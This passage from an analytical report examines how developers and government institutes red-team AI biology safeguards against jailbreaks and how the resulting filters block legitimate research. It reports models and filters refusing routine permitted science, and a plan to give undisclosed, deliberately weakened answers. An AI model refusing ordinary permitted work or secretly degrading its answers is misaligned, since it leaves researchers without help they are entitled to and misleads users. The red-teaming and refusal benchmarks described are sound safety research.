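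Technical files are also difficult to classify. A language model can match a request to the words a constitution uses to describe hazards, but a file of genetic sequences or laboratory measurements may contain none of those words. To tell whether a protein sequence is dangerous, a classifier would have to predict what the protein does, which is a scientific problem. Quan and colleagues needed specialized software even to predict toxicity.

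Files can also be very long. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with classifiers, they cut their stored attacks to at most 20,000 tokens, barely more than the average input in Anthropic's 2025 sample, so their comparison is weak evidence about a hazard deep in a large data file. A developer could add screening software like the kind DNA suppliers use to check orders, which compares sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins. This would help most with copies of known hazards and least with new designs, where the most capable models may add the most risk.

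## Testing the safeguards against jailbreaks

Developers test their safeguards mainly by paying people to try to defeat them. In biology, skilled testers now need hours or days to defeat the safeguards on the best-defended systems, whereas some earlier systems took only minutes. Serious failures have become so rare that counting them isn't enough to tell which of the newer systems is better protected.

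### How a test works

The developer first chooses a set of harmful questions. Anthropic gives testers eight, because it is looking mainly for universal jailbreaks. The ideal set would contain the questions an attacker most needs to ask, but every tester sees the set, and a list of the hardest steps in making a weapon would help an attacker. Developers therefore have good reason to choose milder substitutes.

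Next, the developer recruits testers. Many come through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each weakness they report. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many questions it worked on and how good the answers were. At the top rate, a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000. In July 2026 OpenAI made its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) a continuing private program and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. A bounty attracts reports only if it pays better than the alternatives, so Anthropic planned to watch black markets for jailbreaks that sold for more than its reward.

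Developers also hire specialist firms and search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of attacks by four private firms before the model's release in July. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 hours of computing on data-center chips, equivalent to about 80 years on a single chip.

The developer must also decide what counts as success. Anthropic records a serious failure when one attack gets detailed answers to at least six of the eight questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a harder task, since its top prize required a single prompt that got answers to all five questions in a new conversation without triggering moderation. A tester who needed two prompts would have missed that prize, although two prompts would serve a real attacker almost as well as one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty*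 (2025) had ten questions and also offered $10,000 to the first team that got answers to all of them using several jailbreaks. These rules differ too much for anyone to compare the two companies' safeguards by counting successful attackers.

During testing, the developer records how long people work and how many attempts they make. In their tests, Cunningham and colleagues counted every message to the guarded model as an attempt. They left out users who had 5% or fewer of their messages blocked, because some people might have been using the program for something other than testing.

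Any change to the model, the classifiers or the product can reopen an old weakness, so the developer has to test again. OpenAI revised its safeguards while the four firms were still attacking GPT-5.6, and fixed everything they had found before launch. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

### Scoring the answers

A jailbroken model can produce pages of confident but useless text, so Anthropic scores each answer against a rubric that lists specific details. An unguarded, "helpful-only" model first answers the question several times, and a language model builds the rubric from the details that recur. Language models then check the jailbroken answer against the rubric and award a point for each detail they find. In the 2026 tests, an answer passed if it earned at least half the points that the helpful-only model earned.

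For a question about how to bake a sourdough loaf, the checklist might have ten details, such as the ratio of flour to water, the rising time and the oven temperature. If the unguarded model's answers contained eight of them on average, the pass mark would be four. Length would not affect the result, so two pages of general advice would fail if they contained only three of the details.

The 50% cut-off is a convention and doesn't mark the point at which an answer becomes dangerous. Every detail counts equally, so an answer can reach the cut-off with four minor details or fall short despite containing the three that an attacker most needed. Half the details might be useless to a novice but enough for someone with experience in the field.

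A rubric also measures agreement with the unguarded model instead of accuracy. If that model makes the same mistake every time, a jailbroken answer can earn a point for repeating it. This matters little when measuring how much of the model's ability an attacker can recover, but it means that a rubric score does not measure uplift.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic's case for its 2025 safeguards drew on two rounds of human testing. In the first, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. But this prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be usable, so a practical filter might not have held up as well.

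The second round was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them passed all eight. It estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Progress was slow even on the later questions. The sixth took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader, and the last took at least three more hours for people who had already answered the other seven.

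A real attacker would have no grader to confirm that an answer was good, so someone equally skilled might need longer than these testers did. Only about 1% of those who passed the first question finished the challenge, which suggests that any one person is unlikely to succeed. But most attackers wouldn't have to find a jailbreak themselves, because once one person posts a working jailbreak online, anyone else can use it.

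Anthropic also ran automated tests on the classifiers it was preparing to release, including coverage tests, which measured how much undisguised harmful biology the classifiers recognized. For every prompt from an internal trial about planning an attack, the classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer. They blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic had not expected to block everything in these two public sets, because their makers had left out the most dangerous material. The two percentages are therefore hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked more of the virology questions might be safer or might only obstruct more of virologists' legitimate work.

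Robustness tests measured how well the classifiers recognized disguised requests. Anthropic combined known jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Another test used a separate collection of attacks that had drawn detailed answers from an early system. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for the version that had withstood the invited testers, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters.

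A figure such as 99.7% can hide a serious weakness. The remaining 0.3% comes to about 30 examples, and one jailbreak that worked on all 25 questions would account for 25 of them. Anthropic doesn't report how the misses were distributed. The number of separate jailbreaks that worked on most of the questions would be more informative than the overall percentage.

### What the 2026 counts can show

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four successive classifier systems, this time using questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table adds a 95% interval for each failure rate, calculated from the counts.

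| Design | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval | Jailbreaks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

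The newest system has the lowest failure rate, about a quarter of the oldest system's. But that rate is based on a single failure, so one more would have doubled it.

The intervals show how much chance could have affected each result. They assume that failures follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often a rare event occurs when there are many independent opportunities for it. If a test would produce λ failures on average, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−λ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is λ*e*^(−λ). The interval contains every value of λ that would not make the observed count surprisingly high or surprisingly low, with a 2.5% cut-off at each end. For one failure, the limits are:

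*1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025*

*e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57*

Dividing by 198 gives a rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand attempts. For 13 failures, the same method gives limits of 6.9 and 22.2 failures, or a rate between 0.010 and 0.032 per thousand attempts. The two ranges overlap across most of the older system's range.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The two tests produced 14 serious failures in 893,000 attempts, and 22% of those attempts were against the newest system. If both systems were equally robust, each failure would have had a 22% chance of occurring in the newest system's test, which would be expected to have about three. The chance of it having one or none is:

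*0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15*

If the newest system were no better, a result at least this favorable would still occur about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure (the one-sided *p*-value) to be below 5%, and many set a stricter limit. The newest system may well be better, but these counts alone don't establish it. With only one failure, the test would have needed roughly 295,000 attempts for the *p*-value to fall below 5%.

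The three newer designs, which all process the answer together with the question, had a combined 8 failures in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the oldest design, the chance of so few failures would be about 4.5%. This is some evidence that the change helped, but it is weaker than the 4.5% suggests because the comparison was chosen after the results were known.

The tests also differed in ways that no formula can correct. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave testers sample questions with their rubrics. The systems guarded different models, too. Better-prepared testers should find more failures, so the counts could understate the true improvement. Attempts also aren't independent, because a tester who comes close to succeeding will send many versions of the same idea. The real uncertainty is therefore probably greater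 than the intervals indicate.

Each attempt also took little time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, so they averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or one every half minute. A rate of one in 198,000 attempts therefore makes success seem harder than it was, since the person who succeeded took 30 hours. A more useful measure is one serious failure in roughly a working year of effort. By the same Poisson calculation, the true rate could be as high as about one every 310 hours.

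The time testers needed to find a jailbreak did not rise steadily from older systems to newer ones. They took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four complete jailbreaks of the oldest system, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. Serious failures of the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the single failure of the newest system took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the quickest success against each earlier system took less than 30 hours. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to beat.

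No bounty participant found a jailbreak that passed all eight questions on either of the last two systems, but experts outside the bounty program have found universal jailbreaks of deployed classifiers.

### Government testers

Governments can supply testers who know both biosecurity and jailbreaking, and who don't work for the developer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested.

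The institute compared the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. Breaking the second model's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Once found, the jailbreaks worked almost equally well, with the first model complying with 98% of harmful requests and the second with 89%.

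Two unnamed models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found large differences among systems of about the same age. One recent model took 30 minutes to jailbreak for biological misuse, while another developer's took about ten times as long. A single model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of misuse. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a separate public competition covering many kinds of harmful request, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attacks. The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into it. A buyer or regulator therefore can't infer that a model has good biology safeguards because it is new, capable or well protected against other kinds of misuse.

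OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how this testing works. From May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of the biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the testers helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the monitor judging them, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

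This access let the institute find weaknesses that an outsider would probably have missed, and it sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some weaknesses came from the product's setup, which let harmful material pass without any check, rather than from the classifiers' judgment. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. Tests that count only the final success miss this protection, though it doesn't help against someone who can keep opening new accounts or who develops the jailbreak elsewhere.

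The institute tested GPT-5.6 in 2026 with similar access. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours, and it expected further testing to find more. OpenAI reports no equivalent result for biology. This is weak evidence that the biology safeguards held up better, because the testers may have concentrated on cybersecurity.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's American counterpart, has also attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for this work but don't report its results separately. CAISI's better-documented safeguard work with OpenAI shows the value of outside testers, but it concerned cybersecurity rather than biological misuse. In July 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, with a success rate of about 50%. OpenAI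 fixed them within one business day.

Much of the public information about these tests comes from the companies whose models were tested. Those companies take part voluntarily. The UK institute publishes its own figures but often doesn't name the models. Outsiders can't look up how many hours of expert work it takes to break the biology safeguards of a particular current model.

### Whether jailbreaks still make answers worse

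In 2025 Anthropic expected jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse, and both its planning trial with 24 novices and tests on Claude Opus 4 supported this. In the Opus 4 tests, Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on graduate-level science questions, where the model normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%, and the second jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. But the gap between the two results was already a reason for caution, because an attacker would choose the jailbreak that did less damage.

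Other testers found much smaller losses. The UK institute reports that its universal jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. On a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 completed 83.0% of the tasks with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search and 83.6% without it. This result may not carry over to biology, but it shows that a jailbreak can leave a model's abilities almost intact.

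In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model they tested, lost only 7.7%. They recommend that safety arguments for the most capable models stop relying on jailbreaks to meaningfully reduce performance.

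To illustrate with invented scores, if a weaker model scores 60% on a test and loses a third of its performance when jailbroken, an attacker gets a model that scores 40%. If a stronger model scores 80% and loses 7.7%, the attacker gets one that scores about 74%, which is higher than the weaker model's score without a jailbreak.

The change weakens Anthropic's 2025 argument that poorer answers would limit the risk on days when a public jailbreak was available. For a current model, it would be safer to assume the attacker gets nearly full help on such days. Developers then have to rely more on making jailbreaks rare and short-lived. Answering benchmark questions is very different from coaching a novice through weeks of work, so jailbreaks could reduce the quality of help more in practice than they do on benchmarks. Repeating the 24-person trial with a current model, a current jailbreak and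 many more people would test this directly.

### How tests can mislead

Stand-in questions can make safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. Anthropic used chemical questions in its public challenge and then cited the results in support of classifiers that mainly guarded against biological weapons. It acknowledges that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. A small set of questions can also miss a gap in the safeguards. The UK institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. If a classifier failed to recognize 10% of the dangerous questions in a field, a test of eight randomly chosen questions would miss the problem 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

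When testers stop at the pass mark, jailbreaks seem to reduce the quality of a model's answers more than they really do. In the 2025 challenge, the average passing answer was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. Across all eight, jailbroken answers earned about 69% as many points as the unguarded model's, but the pass marks averaged 63%, so the 69% mostly reflects where Anthropic set them. In its later tests, Anthropic gave testers a reason to keep improving by adding a 5% bonus for each further answer that reached 75% of the unguarded score.

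The system that testers attack may also differ from the one the public uses. Anthropic never deployed the classifiers from its public challenge. It deployed smaller ones that had to block fewer harmless requests, and warned that these might be less robust. OpenAI limited its spring 2026 bounty to GPT-5.5 in one desktop product, so the results may not apply to the same model elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues found that software faults around a classifier can defeat the safeguard as effectively as a jailbreak. Testing only the classifiers would not have revealed that they weren't running in Anthropic's contractor conversations. Testers therefore need to examine the finished product, through every route by which users can reach it.

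Finally, attackers improve with practice, and the people in Anthropic's challenge had little practice at beating classifiers because few commercial models had them in early 2025. A fixed set of old attacks also becomes less informative as developers train against it. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals, without the production classifiers, many of the prompts came from programs that had learned to beat OpenAI's earlier models. Those models were bound to do badly on these prompts, which made the new one look better by comparison. To reduce the problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking program it had not used in training.

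It also tested Astra against attackers that changed their approach as the conversation went on, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt in a series. Attackers can try repeatedly, so this is more realistic than an average over single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, a model would resist 99% of attempts on average but still fail at least once in a series of 100 about 63% of the time.

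## Measuring and reducing the cost to legitimate research

Developers usually report false positives as a share of all the requests their systems handle. That share is tiny, but it doesn't show the effect on biologists, who get many of the blocks despite sending few of the requests. Two studies from July 2026 tested models on biology alone. In one, most models answered nearly every harmless question. In the other, the strictest models refused most ordinary research tasks. Both results are probably right, because a short question and a long research task expose a scientist to the filters in very different ways.

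### What a low block rate can hide

Suppose a system blocks 0.05% of all traffic, the rate Anthropic measured for its newest published classifier design. If every block falls on biology, and biology makes up 1% of traffic, the system blocks one biology request in twenty:

*0.05% ÷ 1% = 5%*

The blocks will cluster within biology too. If a tenth of the biology requests come from virologists, and they get all the blocks, the system stops half of what they ask. The developer can still say truthfully that 99.95% of requests get through. (The 1% and the tenth are invented.)

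Because attackers are rare, a block can be weak evidence that a user is malicious. Suppose one request in a million is malicious and the classifier catches every one, while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the rest. In a million requests, it blocks one malicious request and about 500 legitimate ones, so a blocked user has roughly a 0.2% chance of being an attacker. Since the classifier already catches every malicious request, only a lower false-positive rate can raise that chance, and the rate would have to fall 500-fold for half the blocks to be correct.

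Blocking 500 legitimate requests may still be justified if it stops one serious attacker, so the ratio alone doesn't make a filter disproportionate. At that ratio, though, a single block is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. A developer that suspended every blocked user would suspend about 500 innocent people for each attacker.

### BioTIER: direct questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 questions to measure both kinds of error at once. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions, and each question had to pass three rounds of expert review. The researchers work at SecureBio. Several AI firms helped fund the benchmark's development but had no say in its content or analysis.

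The benchmark has three sets of questions, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Only people testing whether developers have removed this knowledge from a model |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research with notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of engineering viruses | Verified scientists |
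| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

A model does well if it refuses the 398 questions in the top two sets and answers the 144 in the last. Ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology are close to the boundary by design. They include epidemiology, biosafety rules and the history of weapons programs, covered at the level of a textbook or policy paper.

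Each model got every question ten times between April and July 2026, with no tools and no follow-up. A block by the provider's filter counted as a refusal. Three small language models judged the other responses by majority vote, and all three agreed about 96% of the time. They counted a response as an answer if it gave the substance the user had asked for, even with warnings, and as a refusal if it gave only general information instead. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the scores measure what a model will discuss, not how much it would help an attacker.

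Refusal rates on the risky questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open-weight model, to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and some answered practically all of them. Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. The other heavily guarded Claude models answered between 86% and 89%.

High refusal rates don't always come with so many false positives. In May, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the risky questions and answered at least 95% of the harmless ones. Raising the refusal rate by the last 15 points or so seems to cause most of the false positives, although comparing different companies' models gives only a rough guide.

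Most of the wrong refusals were in the near-boundary themes. Sonnet 4.6 refused 33 harmless questions in at least seven of the ten runs, and 23 of those came from these themes. For Opus 4.7 it was 21 out of 28. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict at the margin of risk rather than restrictive of biology in general. That is mostly right, but the near-boundary themes contain only 60 of the 144 questions. Sonnet 4.6 refused 38% of those, but it also refused 12% of the rest, including three of the six questions on protein engineering. A biochemist asking ordinary questions would probably see the problem as broader than the margin.

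The strictest models didn't reliably refuse dangerous questions either. One of the most dangerous themes, which the paper leaves unnamed for safety, has 12 questions. The four strictest models answered between six and ten of them, and most of the 52 models answered all 12. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless questions about proteins but answered half the questions in this theme, which the specialists wanted models to refuse to discuss with almost everyone.

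### Large shifts within weeks

On July 2, Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models, using the same questions and scoring. Three of the four had changed a great deal since May.

| Model | Risky questions refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

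None of the four models' results on the harmless questions changed by more than about two points. None of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the API in May, but almost all of them did in July, so Google had evidently put a filter in front of the model. Marshall and colleagues take these results as evidence that a developer can make a model much safer without making it less useful.

The evidence about the general public is good, but the evidence about scientists is much weaker because BioTIER counts a refused dual-use question as a success. Gemini's new filter may have blocked many virologists without lowering either score.

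A published refusal rate also goes out of date quickly, even when the model's name stays the same. Anyone choosing a model for a laboratory would need to test it again shortly before starting work, and probably during the project.

### BioSecBench-Refusal: whole research tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using files and software tools. Fourteen specialists wrote 107 tasks, of which 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are fictional requests that look like research but conceal a hazard that an agent can find only by working through the attached data.

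Half of the paper's 16 authors, including both lead authors, work for LatchBio or American Wetware, companies with a commercial interest in AI agents that refuse fewer biology requests. The tests ran on LatchBio's platform. Only two of the tasks are public, which is normal for biosecurity research but prevents most readers from checking how typical the routine tasks are.

The study covered ten models from four developers in 16 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with a concealed hazard. Claude Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard. This gap was wider for work that needs stricter laboratory containment, at least up to the third of the four biosafety levels. About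 10% of runs produced nothing usable, and Wintermute and colleagues counted these as not blocked, so the true refusal rates may be slightly higher.

Most refusals came from the providers' filters. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Blocking a request prevents the model from examining the data, which is the only place the hazard is visible.

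Across the 16 combinations, the refusal rates for the two kinds of task had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to the wording of a request instead of the biology behind it. The correlation alone can't establish that, because the two rates would also rise and fall together if the filters correctly recognized the subject as biology and blocked broadly.

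The higher refusal rate on routine work is better evidence, but it partly reflects how the specialists wrote the tasks. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the specialists kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous ones. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether wording can mislead a filter, but it doesn't estimate how often real scientists and attackers get blocked.

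In a second version of the test, the agents had to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok models refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. Wintermute and colleagues find this promising and expect safeguards to move from screening words toward reasoning about the biology. They call the result preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few agents could reason about the tasks.

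The same change made GPT-5.5 turn down much more legitimate work. In one harness, it turned down 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, on top of the 40% its filter had already blocked. It had turned down 4% when asked just to do them. For scientists, a small gain in detection would not make up for the extra refusals.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

GPT-5.5, which was in both studies, answered roughly 98% or more of the harmless questions in BioTIER, but it and its filter refused 44% of the routine research tasks in the other.

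The length of the work explains part of the difference. An agent might open a file, run a program, interpret the output and plan the next analysis, and a block at any of these steps can end the task. If a filter wrongly stopped 2% of steps at random, a 30-step task would fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). The real failure rate would be lower because the steps of one project resemble each other, so a project that passes the early checks will often pass the later ones. Still, a false-positive rate that is barely noticeable in a chat can make an agent unreliable.

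The studies also define legitimate research differently. BioTIER's harmless set leaves out dual-use research, whereas many of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal resemble dual-use research. The vaccine researcher's question about her failing cultures would probably belong in BioTIER's middle set, where refusing improves a model's score. A model could therefore score very well on BioTIER but give her almost no help.

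BioTIER is the better guide to whether students, patients and journalists can get answers about biology. BioSecBench-Refusal is more useful to a laboratory deciding whether to rely on an agent, although the paper says that even an ideal agent might refuse some of the routine tasks. Neither study followed working scientists through their own projects and recorded how many they finished. A developer could do that with volunteers and report the results by field, which would be far more informative than a block rate for all traffic.

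### Blocks during a hantavirus outbreak

Wrongly blocking a request does the most harm in an emergency, when researchers can't wait for a developer to retrain its filter. Constantin, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during an outbreak of hantavirus, a family of viruses that spread mainly from rodents. Constantin gives the case only one sentence and doesn't say what the researchers asked, which model they used or how long the block lasted, so it is unclear whether the block harmed the response to the outbreak.

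*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, an anonymous post from May 2026, describes a smaller incident in more detail. A user called pell reported that the chat stopped after they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. A notice said that the model's extra safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats" and gave the user the option to send feedback or continue with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

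One unverified post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the BioTIER results, in which Opus 4.7 failed to answer about a fifth of the harmless questions. The replacement, Sonnet 4, refused only 28.1% of BioTIER's risky questions, compared with 95.5% for Opus 4.7, so Anthropic was evidently relying on the older model's more limited knowledge, rather than its refusals, to reduce risk.

### The change to Claude Fable 5

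Anthropic applied the same idea on a far larger scale with Fable 5. At launch, a classifier stopped the model from answering a broad range of biology requests, and a weaker "fallback" model answered them instead. The fallback was at first Claude Opus 4.8, according to a company notice quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and later Opus 5.

Users asking about biology at least saw a notice when this happened. Anthropic originally planned for Fable 5 to give deliberately weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI without telling users (Fortune, 2026). After an outcry, the company apologized and made those restrictions visible too. A hidden switch would be especially harmful in biology, because a researcher might spend weeks on an experiment designed by a weaker model than the one she thought she was using.

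According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the broad block still caused many problems, with harmless requests setting off the safeguards and sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

On August 7, Anthropic announced the narrower classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly because everyday health and teaching questions no longer triggered them. Doctors could also get more help with clinical work.

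About 15 of every 100 fallbacks remained after the change, and these were concentrated among the people who most needed the stronger model. A virologist whose questions all still triggered fallbacks would have noticed no improvement. With virology, toxicology and molecular design still blocked, Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

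Anthropic also kept what it calls a safety margin, so the classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. The company says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. That is a weaker assurance than a detection rate, so the 85% figure is much better evidence of the change's benefit than of its risk.

The restriction on professional work has outlasted Fable 5, since Fable 5.2 also came with strong biology safeguards in November.

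### The complaint and the defence

Much of the work scientists want help with is already in print. Every routine task in BioSecBench-Refusal has a published paper behind it, so a model that refuses one applies a stricter standard than the journal's. This strictness doesn't add much safety, since even the strictest system in the study let through 38% of the concealed hazards. Someone who hides their purpose may therefore get help that a researcher who describes her pathogen honestly is refused. The best models also tend to have the tightest restrictions, so the tools that could help vaccine research most are often the hardest to use for it.

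Refusals disrupt research more when they are unpredictable. Wintermute and colleagues saw refusals vary between runs of the same task, and BioTIER found large changes within weeks. A laboratory can work around a fixed rule, but it can't easily plan a six-month project around an assistant that may stop helping in the second month. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". Boyle has a business interest in the matter, but patients without one would also wait longer for treatments, and nobody counts how many.

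In reply, developers point to attackers who look like scientists. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, summarizes five real cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, in which users evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judges that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Users from such programs would easily sound like professional researchers.

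A model's help with a method can add risk even when the method is already published, because the model can adapt it to a new purpose and help fix it when it fails, whereas a journal's readers have to make it work themselves. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes two specialists who take this danger seriously. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some attack ideas written by AI "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, an expert on biological weapons, says that experienced attackers often struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Kuhn also co-wrote *BioSecBench-Refusal*, which documents excessive refusals.

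Anthropic adds that no precise filter existed in June and that waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users, including the many who never ask about biology.

The developers have the stronger case for virology and toxin research, at least when they can judge a request only by its text. Their case is weak for ordinary biology, because explaining a blood test or the basics of protein structure gives an attacker very little, and Anthropic took only about two months to stop blocking most such questions once it tried.

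### Comparing the remedies

Narrower definitions of what classifiers should block offer the largest gain for the least risk. The August update worked mainly by changing the written rules, and in the 2025 research on Anthropic's classifiers, broader rules had raised false positives several times over. BioTIER could serve as a starting point because it already separates the topics that almost nobody should get help with from those that verified scientists need. But a narrower definition can only release material that is safe for everyone. That excludes the dual-use questions in the middle, which BioTIER also recommends that models refuse to answer for the general public.

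Even with good rules, a classifier given few examples of harmless questions about dangerous subjects will tend to flag questions because of their subject alone. Marshall and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested models on many kinds of harm. OR-Bench found that, across 32 models, those that blocked more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. FalseReject found that extra training on structured reasoning could reduce wrong refusals without making the models less safe, which suggests that the trade-off can be improved.

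For biology, the most useful harmless examples would come from practicing scientists and include their data files and long agent sessions. The benchmarks already identify areas where such examples are needed, such as protein engineering and the evolution of pathogens. Developers shouldn't train on the benchmark questions, because scores would rise whether or not the classifier had improved. SecureBio has withheld some questions to detect this. Adding harmless examples also creates a security risk, because each one trains the classifier to allow similar requests, and attackers can imitate them.

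Partial answers suit people who want to understand something. OpenAI's safe completions, for example, give a student most of what they need. Partial answers work less well for an agent, because an analysis with a missing step may be useless. There is also little evidence on their value. BioTIER counts general information as a refusal, so a helpful partial answer gets the same score as a curt "no".

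Fallback models let a conversation continue, but how much the user loses depends on the question. A weaker model can explain a blood test about as well as a stronger one, so a patient loses almost nothing. A scientist designing a new protein may lose the abilities they needed the stronger model for. This loss is hard to avoid because a fallback protects the public only to the extent that the weaker model is less able to help. Fallbacks therefore reduce the harm from false positives on easy questions, but researchers with hard questions still need access to the stronger model.

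Appeals would let a person correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 50,000. If users appealed 1% of these blocks and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the developer would need about 83 hours of expert time a day, or about ten full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that. The reviewers' decisions would also supply the kind of harmless examples that the classifier lacks.

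Slow appeals would be a problem, since an answer two days later is little help to someone in the middle of an outbreak, or to an agent that has stopped halfway through a task. A developer could give public-health agencies a line for urgent appeals, which might have spared the CDC researchers some of their difficulty. Attackers could also appeal, and learn from the replies which requests are allowed. A reviewer who sees only the text of the request has little more information than the classifier, and would need to know who is asking to decide the hard cases.

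## Giving vetted researchers access

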